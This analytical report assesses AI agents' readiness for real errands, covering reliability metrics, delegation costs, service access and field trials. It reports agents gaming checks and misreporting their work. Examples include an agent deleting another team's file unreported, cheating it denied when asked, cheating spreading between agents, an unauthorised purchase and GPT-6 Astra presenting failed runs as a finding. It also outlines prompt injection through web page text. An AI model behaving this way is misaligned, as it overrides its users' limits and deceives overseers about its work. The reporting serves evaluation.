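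Agents are worse at noticing errors that produce no error message, such as choosing the wrong stick. After each agent finished, the researchers asked how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On customer service tasks, they had also generally improved at telling which of their attempts had failed. But on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, they had not noticeably improved at this, and some of the latest models were worse. Kokotajlo's reply therefore holds better for errands where more of the possible mistakes produce an error message.

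### Succeeding every time

An office that orders paper every week needs the agent to succeed every week. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds, on which an inconsistent agent can still score well.

GPT-5's three-way split near its time horizon, between tasks with constant success, constant failure and mixed results, is a good example. If the mixed tasks were coin tosses, its pass^4 would be

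*⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (½)⁴ + ⅓ × 0 ≈ 35%*

and its pass@4 would be 65%. An agent with an even chance on every task would also average 50%, but its pass^4 would be only 6%.

The measure became well known through τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests, such as refunds and booking changes, by talking to a simulated customer and calling tools. The best agent in the original tests, based on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. A successor, τ²-bench (2025), added technical support calls in which the customer also has to take steps such as changing a phone setting.

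Low scores on such tests are partly due to errors in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly every time gets a pass^k of zero for it. Accuracy rose considerably for all models on the corrected set, but consistency did not reliably improve.

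METR's software tasks show the same effect of repetition. Zhao cites an analysis in which requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 on average. If that still holds, a 27-hour horizon shrinks to about 11 or 12 hours. The reduction would be fourfold if the failure rate were constant and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, so some tasks must suit an agent much better than others of that length. Zhao also reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. This is encouraging for anyone with one recurring errand, because they can learn more about it from a few trial runs than from a benchmark average.

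Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over that period. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Many models were still sensitive to harmless changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

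Part of the flat trend may come from how the researchers scored consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is *(2p − 1)²*, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from always failing to succeeding half the time therefore scores as less consistent. The measure correctly separates reliability from ability, but pass^k is more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and predates the latest models of autumn 2026.

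### When delegation pays

The success rate an agent needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that handing over a task saves 20 minutes if the agent succeeds, checking the result takes 4 minutes either way, and a failure costs 60 minutes. The expected gain, in minutes, is

*20p − 4 − 60(1 − p) = 80p − 64*

which is positive when *p* is above 80%. In general, if success saves *s*, checking costs *c* and a failure costs *F*, delegation pays when

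*p > (c + F) ÷ (s + F)*

| Cost of a failure | Example | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The user discards a bad draft | 20% |
| 60 minutes | Someone has to return the wrong goods | 80% |
| 600 minutes | A missing part stops a day's work | 97.4% |
| 6,000 minutes | Staff have to rebuild a deleted customer database | 99.7% |

The earlier estimate that supervised shopping is worthwhile above 30% comes from the same calculation with *F* set to zero, because the check caught every mistake before any payment.

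The formula can also show when to stop checking. Suppose a mistake wastes 60 minutes if someone checks the run and 600 if nobody does. Skipping the check saves 4 minutes per run but wastes another 540 whenever a run fails, so it saves time overall only if fewer than 0.74% of runs fail. An agent with a success rate between 80% and 99.3% is therefore worth using under supervision but not worth leaving alone. This wide range probably explains much of the delay between supervised and unsupervised use.

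Showing that an agent has passed the upper limit also takes many trials. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the success rate is above 99.3% needs about 400 trials in a row without a failure. Five runs of 26 tasks give only 130 trials. Even if those were independent and all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the same confidence level.

Agents can be left alone first on tasks that are easy to undo, such as programming, because *F* is small. It is larger for tasks such as emailing customers, since a sent email can't be taken back. Raising *F* from 60 to 600 minutes raises the required success rate from 80% to 97.4%. At the current doubling time, agents reach the higher rate about 11 months later on the constant-failure-rate model and 19 months later on the Weibull curve. Spending limits, free returns and refundable bookings lower *F*, so they can allow unsupervised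 use sooner even if the agent doesn't improve.

The average time lost to a failure depends heavily on rare disasters. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If we suppose that a negligible failure loses no time, a minor one 30 minutes, a significant one 5 hours and a severe one 100 hours, the average is about 264 minutes, and severe cases account for three quarters of it. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance, so the true share of severe cases may be lower. The site also doesn't count successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

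A confirmation step does not always limit the damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention that in 2025 OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase without asking the user to confirm it, as it should have. In their τ-bench runs, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often and serious violations were rare.

### Failures that look like success

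The delegation sum assumes that a check finds the failures. Some agents produce work that passes the check without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to look for it before publishing a time horizon, and rescores runs where necessary.

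In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range of rates.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
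| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Someone who checked only the free space would have concluded the agent had done well.

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. But Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to catch cheating, and an agent buying a USB stick may have fewer opportunities to cheat.

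Even a low rate of invisible failures can cancel the benefit of delegation. For the same task as before, suppose that 5% of runs fail visibly and lose 60 minutes each, while a share *b* fail invisibly and lose 600 minutes each. The expected gain is *12 − 620b* minutes per task, so delegation stops saving time when *b* passes 1.9%. An agent with invisible failures in 0.8% of runs would save 7 minutes per task, and one with 4.1% would lose 13.

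Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on computer security tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated without being told to, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

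Using several agents does not make their errors independent, because when agents share their work, one bad shortcut can spread to most of the team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did so after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

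For purchases, the best evidence is a record that the agent did not write, such as the shop's confirmation or the card statement. These records show what the agent bought and what it cost. They don't show whether the agent stopped at the first acceptable offer when the user had asked for the cheapest one. The user has to repeat some of the search to find that out.

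## Checking whether online services let agents in

A benchmark score predicts an agent's usefulness only if the agent can reach the shop. Even if the agent from the USB stick example becomes reliable enough to leave alone, the shop may have no API for placing orders, and its website may refuse automated visitors. If the agent gets in, it may still face a login, a CAPTCHA, and a request from the bank for the cardholder to approve the payment on a phone. A better model helps little with most of these obstacles, because the shop or the bank decides whether the agent can proceed.

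How much this matters depends on the errand. Suppose each online service admits agents with a probability of 40%, independently of the others. If five shops sell the stick and the user doesn't mind which one supplies it, the chance that at least one admits the agent is

*1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%*

If each service independently has a 40% chance of letting agents in, the chance that one particular airline, hotel and restaurant all do, as a trip might require, is only 0.4³ ≈ 6%. Shops don't decide independently, since many run on the same software and may follow its provider's policy. But blocked access should still delay "buy a USB stick", which an agent can do at any of many shops, much less than "reorder what I bought on Amazon".

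### Why services and agents waited for each other

In 2023 most online services had no API, and Rickard saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Agents are more useful when they can take more actions, and he thought they could act reliably only through APIs. But companies had little reason to build APIs until agents were common. They would then rush to build them, for fear of losing the customers that agents bring. If nothing else had changed, useful agents might have arrived years after models became good enough to power them.

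MCP, a shared standard for connecting agent programs to services, has made it cheaper for a service to support agents before other services do. Ten agent programs and a thousand services need up to 10,000 separate connectors without a shared standard, but about 1,010 with one, since each program and each service needs only one connector. A service can therefore justify building an interface for far fewer agent customers than before.

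Agents don't always use the tools they are given. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave computer-use agents MCP tools as well as a mouse and keyboard. Even the reasoning model called a tool on fewer than one task in five. About three quarters of the tasks had a tool that applied, so missing tools explain only part of this. In the media player VLC, nearly every task had an applicable tool, but neither model ever called one. The number of services with MCP servers is therefore a poor guide to how much agents do through them.

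Computer use avoids the problem because the shop doesn't have to build anything. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the effect of a click depends on the window layout, the timing and any notification that pops up, none of which affects an API request. Rickard thought computer use might work but would always be slower.

A company with many users can also persuade services to build interfaces by offering them customers. OpenAI did this with plugins in 2023 and tried it on a larger scale with checkout inside ChatGPT in 2025.

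### How much an API helps

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared browsing with API use on WebArena's working copies of websites. All the agents used GPT-4o. The browsing agent read each page's structure as text, then clicked and typed. The API agent wrote short programs that sent API requests, and could not browse. A hybrid agent could choose either method at each step.

| Site | API endpoints | API quality | Browsing | API | Hybrid |
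|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Copy of Reddit | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Several sites at once | – | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Average | | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

One task was to count a programmer's changes to a project. The API agent did it with three lines of code. The browsing agent scrolled through everyone else's changes until it had used all 15 of its steps, then answered zero.

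The researchers also examined 100 of the API agent's tasks. Half were impossible with the available APIs, and the agent completed 33 of the other 50. Missing APIs caused about three times as many failures as the agent's own mistakes. On the copy of Reddit, the API agent's success rate doubled from 9.4% to 18.9% when the researchers added 13 endpoints to the original 18 without changing the model.

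To make this comparison possible, the researchers had to look up the APIs by hand, have GPT-4o write missing documentation and build extra Reddit endpoints. They also noted that Amazon had no API for shopping, so an agent without a browser could not have bought anything there.

The API agent's advantage shrank quickly as models improved. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, a research preview from early 2025, scored 58.1% on WebArena using only the screen, mouse and keyboard, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. That is 19 points above the hybrid agent. The comparison is unequal because OpenAI had a newer model trained to use a computer, but it suggests that better training can help more than access to an API.

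*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, November 2026) reports a fairer test, in which the same model used the same operations through a screen and through a text API. Its scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and were higher with the screen on two. The tasks involved navigating simulated buildings and marking objects in 3D scans and videos, so they are weak evidence about shopping. Aggarwal and Welleck also built both interfaces, so neither lacked a function that the other had. They cite similar results from the ApprenticeBench benchmark, on which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs.

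APIs still worked best in a test of business software earlier in the year. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested an agent with one general tool for sending API requests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that agent completed 73.5% of tasks, more than agents that used web pages, a fixed list of tools or a command line. The agents with the tool list and the command line cost $0.51 and $0.56 per task. Both are slightly over the $0.50 limit in the sample question about supervised shopping, though business tasks are probably longer than a purchase.

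Adding tools can also make agents use more tokens. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that this generally happened to web agents on WebArena when they had tools as well as a browser. The increase was largest for an agent with a huge library of API tools, which spent extra steps finding and choosing tools. Song and colleagues' API agent also took extra steps. The tasks it could solve required 2.1 API calls on average, but it took 7.8 steps per task across the benchmark, mostly to look up documentation, fix errors and check results.

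A forecaster should therefore expect an API to save agents steps when the tools are few and well chosen, but should no longer assume that agents need one to succeed. APIs may now be more useful as evidence of consent, because a shop that builds a checkout API for agents has agreed to serve them.

### One purchase as a chain of permissions

Even the $4.30 order for a USB stick depends on several permissions, and the two routes handle them differently.

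| Link | Through a checkout API | Through the customer's own login |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's program authenticates each request | The shop sees the customer's account, and may not know that software is using it |
| Delegated authority | The customer approves this order | The agent can do whatever the login allows |
| Payment | A one-time token with a maximum charge | The card saved in the account |
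| Refund | The shop returns the money to the card | The customer or the agent requests it from the account |
| Liability | The requests show what the agent ordered and what the customer approved | The shop's records may show only that the customer placed an order |

An agent can be allowed to buy the stick but not to return it. The payment token has expired by the time the parcel arrives, and the shop may ask the customer to log in and explain what was wrong. If the customer has to do this, the agent can handle the purchase unsupervised only when nothing goes wrong.

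Liability is the least settled part of a purchase made by an agent. Suppose a customer wanted a product with 32 GB and received one with 16 GB. The shop is at fault if its product feed gave the wrong capacity. If the feed was right and the agent misread it, the answer depends on consumer law, the card company's rules and the terms the customer accepted from the agent's developer. Fault is even harder to assign if the customer glanced at the order and clicked "Buy".

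### Payment standards and what became of Instant Checkout

Two standards from September 2025 cover different parts of this chain. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from the USB stick example, governs the exchange between the agent and the shop. The protocol also supports MCP, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025).

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that the customer authorised a purchase. The customer signs a "mandate", a digital record that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. A cart mandate covers an exact order that the customer has seen. An intent mandate sets conditions in advance, such as a 32 GB memory stick for under $10 by Friday. The agent can then buy while the customer is away, whereas OpenAI's checkout required a click for each order. If the customer later disputes the charge, the shop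 and the bank can compare the order with the mandate. Shops don't have to adopt either AP2 or OpenAI's standard.

Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, was the first big test of the Agentic Commerce Protocol. It launched on 29 September 2025 with Etsy sellers, and OpenAI said that over a million Shopify merchants would follow soon. The training company Enterprise DNA reports that only around 30 of those merchants, or about 0.003%, had completed the set-up when OpenAI retired the feature.

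Vaughn says in Forkast that the feature was gone by 4 March 2026. Enterprise DNA dates the change to 24 March, the day OpenAI explained it to CNBC. Approved partners still have the beta, so the feature is probably best described as "withdrawn from general use".

OpenAI found that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete purchases there, according to the news site TechRound. This fits Rickard's argument, since shoppers have little reason to use a checkout that few shops accept, and shops have little reason to join one that few shoppers use. But shoppers may also have preferred to pay on a site they knew, and the low sales are consistent with either explanation. Either way, publishing a standard and announcing partners was not enough to get shops and shoppers to adopt the checkout, even for a company with ChatGPT's audience.

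OpenAI then turned to deals with large companies. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* lists Instacart, Target, Expedia and Booking.com among those building their own apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI earns a commission on the buyers ChatGPT sends to merchants. Instacart and Expedia were also among the first plugin partners in 2023. Deals get agents into some services, but often into the same few large ones.

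### Amazon against shopping agents

Amazon has resisted outside agents more than any other large retailer. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and buys things for them.

Amazon's complaint was partly that Comet did not reveal when an agent was shopping and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Amazon argued that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It compared agents to food delivery apps, which identify themselves and accept that a restaurant may decline to take part. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions and that Amazon was applying a law meant for computer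 break-ins too broadly.

Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case that Facebook won against a company called Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have given that third party their passwords. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on similar grounds.

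The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best price.

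Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling stood, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported on 11 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law, which the appeals court had left open. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. A false statement about how those servers work could matter a great deal, given the court's reasoning. The case is still undecided, and Perplexity has so far won only the removal of a temporary ban.

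The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents either. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a pop-up about an unauthorised AI agent. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent uses those details without seeing them.

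Muse may also have a weaker legal position than Comet. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If its requests go straight from there to Amazon, Meta's position looks more like Power Ventures' than Perplexity's.

Amazon also has a commercial motive for blocking agents. TechSpot puts its advertising revenue at $68 billion last year, around 10% of its total, and sponsored products are less likely to influence an agent that searches for the cheapest option. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. The security concerns may still be valid. But agents that identify themselves are easier to block, so developers have little reason to follow a disclosure rule if they expect to be refused access.

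Other companies have welcomed agents, as Shopify did with Muse. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers to divide roughly into those that want to keep shoppers' attention for themselves and those that don't mind where an order comes from. PYMNTS reports that Amazon has signalled openness to working with outside agents, so it may change sides too. A signed agreement is stronger evidence that agents will have access than a court victory, because a shop that loses in court can still block agents by technical means.

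Some blocks are only requests. In late 2025 Amazon added two of OpenAI's crawlers to its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't legally binding and that a crawler can ignore it. A survey that counts such files as blocks will therefore overstate how many attempts at access fail.

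### Text that misleads an agent

Agents' owners also have reasons to restrict access. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) describes a browsing loop in which a page's text enters the same context as the user's instructions, and the model may mistake that text for instructions. Someone who can put text on a page, for example in a product review, may be able to make the agent do something its user never asked for, an attack called prompt injection.

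An API reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because product descriptions and reviews can contain the same text even when they arrive as labelled data.

The earlier reliability calculations treat mistakes as accidents, so they don't apply to this kind of failure. Even if an agent resists 99.9% of misleading pages, an attacker can keep trying new ones until one works, then use that page on many customers. Tests on honest websites reveal little about this risk.

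The usual response is to limit what a misled agent can do. A cautious owner might let it read any website but buy only from approved shops, keep it out of email and bank accounts, cap its spending and require approval for payments. Each limit reduces the damage an attack can do, but most of them also mean that a person has to supervise the agent again. An agent may therefore be able to run an office's purchasing some time before a cautious owner gives it the permissions it needs.

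### What to count

The number of services that offer an interface for agents is the easiest figure to find and to inflate. A forecaster should count only interfaces that accept orders today, leaving out partners that have only been announced and interfaces that only answer searches. Weighting shops by sales also gives a better measure, since one decision by Amazon affects more purchases than decisions by thousands of small shops.

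Blocked attempts and purchases completed without a person require a trial or a company's logs. Suppose a tester sends an agent on 200 errands, to shops chosen in proportion to their sales, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Errands |
|---|---|
| The shop or bank blocked the agent | 60 |
| The agent got in but failed | 20 |
| Correct order, but a person had to log in or approve something | 90 |
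| Correct order, and no person helped after the first instruction | 30 |

Services blocked the agent on 30% of errands. It completed 86% of the errands where it got in, or 60% of all errands, but only 15% without a person's help. A forecasting question therefore has to define both the numerator and the denominator of the completion rate. It should also specify whether an errand counts if the shop's terms forbid agents.

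The dates extrapolated from time horizons estimate when agents will have the ability, and services may open up before or after that. The two processes run at the same time, so the forecast should be the later of the two dates, not the sum of the two waits. Access has no doubling time to extrapolate. It depends on a fairly small number of companies and courts, and can change as quickly as it did for Muse's users on a Sunday evening in September.

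## Testing agents on real work

A trial on real work tests an agent's ability, reliability and access together. An agent asked to buy paper for an office may fail because it misread the request, because the shop blocked it, or because the only person who knew the right paper size was away. The trial shows whether the paper arrived, which is what matters to the office, but finding the cause of a failure takes more work.

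Most benchmarks remove such difficulties so that every model faces the same test. WebShop's instructions gave the product, finish and price limit, but people making real requests often leave out something they only think of when they see the wrong result. Bing Liu, director of research at the data company Scale AI, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents could write reports and solve software problems well, but that ambiguous briefs, complex tool use and long tasks still challenged most leading models. In a real trial, websites also change, other people bargain or don't reply, and mistakes cost money.

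These conditions make a trial hard to repeat. If one agent fails in June and a newer one succeeds in December, the reason may be that the shop simplified its checkout in between.

### Asking agents to earn money

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed the million-dollar test, the best-known proposal for testing agents on real work. An AI system would get $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to research what sells, find a manufacturer, negotiate and market the product. People could still approve certain steps, such as opening a bank account.

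Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, put it more simply that spring: "The ultimate test for an LLM agent is to make money." In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, treated passing this test as a possible warning sign. If agents could legally earn a profit on their own, without a low ceiling on the amount, they might soon be able to reinvest it and seek more resources. He asked how much direction the agent would need at the start and whether its method would keep working when conditions changed. He also wanted people to say in advance whether a success would worry them.

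The test has two advantages over most benchmarks. Paying customers are harder to fool than an automatic scorer, and profit has no upper limit.

But profit also depends on luck. A fair bet that turns $100,000 into $1 million wins one time in ten, so if 1,000 people each gave an agent the money and every agent made that bet, about 100 would pass. People would probably hear only about those 100. A convincing version of the test would therefore register every attempt beforehand, ban gambling and fraud, and subtract the model's fees and the value of any human help. Even then, a failure would be little evidence against the lower levels of usefulness, because an agent that reliably buys USB sticks for its user saves time but earns nothing.

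### Project Vend

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tried something similar on a much smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent had to make a profit without going bankrupt. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent knowing, also acted as its wholesalers.

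The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave discounts to people who argued, and within days of announcing a plan to end discount codes, it was offering them again. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

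The agent was good at finding suppliers, which resembles an ordinary benchmark task. A test of short, separate purchases would not have revealed the agent's worst mistakes, which came from dealing with customers who wanted a bargain and from failing to apply what it had learned the week before.

Anthropic published the results of a second phase that December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). The shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices in a web browser. It was still not allowed to pay for anything, so that it would have to ask a person before each purchase. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

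One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before it answered a request. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

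People also had to step in when the agents dealt with customers. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The shopkeeper offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the same test in their newsroom, the reporters found ways to get free goods.

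The second phase is good evidence that an agent can run most of a small shop under supervision, but not that better models alone caused the improvement. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions as the trial went on. Its staff had also tired of pressing for discounts, so the later agent faced easier customers. Anyone citing the profits as evidence of paid replacement would have to count the cost of the people who approved purchases, stocked the machines and sorted out disputes.

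### The AI Village

Sage, a non-profit, gives agents more freedom in its AI Village, which it launched in April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and the agents share a group chat while the public watches. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Four agents raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. Viewers could message them during that period, so some of the ideas and encouragement came from people. The agents' next goal was to write a story and share it at an event, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear it.

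These results are real but hard to interpret. Some donors and guests probably took part because AI agents had asked them to, and that interest would fade if thousands of agents asked. The same applies to Anthropic's staff, who are unusual customers for a vending machine.

The village also showed that agents can take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, which few benchmarks measure. In December 2025, when the goal was to perform random acts of kindness, one agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. A scoring method that counted kind messages would have counted that email as a success.

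### Comparing agents with freelancers

The Remote Labor Index can give a success rate, unlike Project Vend and the AI Village, which each follow a few agents through one long series of events. For the index, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, 230 of them are private so that developers can't train models on them.

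The agent receives the client's brief and files, and works without human help. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects where they consider the agent's work at least as good. The best agent at the launch in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

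The newest figures, from mid-2026, are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The project counts below are calculated from the published rates. The intervals show how much the rates could vary if the 240 projects are a random sample of such work.

| Agent's model | Projects accepted | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch (Manus) | 6 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
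| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |

The odds of acceptance rose about sevenfold in under eight months. If they rose that much again in the same time, the acceptance rate would be about 58% in early 2027. But this extrapolation uses only two data points, and part of the rise came from a better set-up. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out.

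The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. At those limits, each accepted project could cost up to $600 with Opus 4.8 and about $950 with Fable 5, because the client also pays for the rejected attempts. The client would also have to work out which results to reject, which is hard to automate. The researchers built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the client had asked for was crude. The judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice the model's poor quality.

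On the index, agents did not fail more often at jobs that take people longer. They finished some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The formula for turning a time horizon into a date therefore doesn't work for this mixture of tasks.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. But they warn that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find the client, agree on the brief and respond when the client changes their mind.

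### Partial credit and office work

Agents often get office tasks partly right, which makes their work harder to score. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024), from the forecasting company FutureSearch, was an early attempt to deal with this. It tested agents on eight research tasks like those FutureSearch did for clients in finance and consulting. One task was to list every Chinese AI lab that had used more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. The agents searched the live web and ran code without human help, but could not click buttons or read charts.

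For each task, the researchers listed the strategies that might work and the steps in each. A completed step scored 1 and a partly completed step scored ⅓. Half of the final score was the average step score for the agent's best strategy, and the other half depended on the answer. An agent that found everything it needed but never combined it into an answer would therefore get 50% without producing anything its client could use.

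Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview did best on average. The most successful design had one agent that only delegated work to others. The models are now far out of date, and each agent attempted each task only once, but the scoring method is still useful for tracking progress.

Epoch AI has since applied a stricter standard, testing models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and studying data centres. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

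In tests by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the task requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* stresses that meeting 65% still means failing the task, since Epoch would reject or send back such work from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with such a small token budget that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

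The November round tested newer versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Models often relied on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

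These two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, according to a later *Epoch Brief* by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026). But the two models differ by 17 points on real work, so someone choosing between them can't rely on the index.

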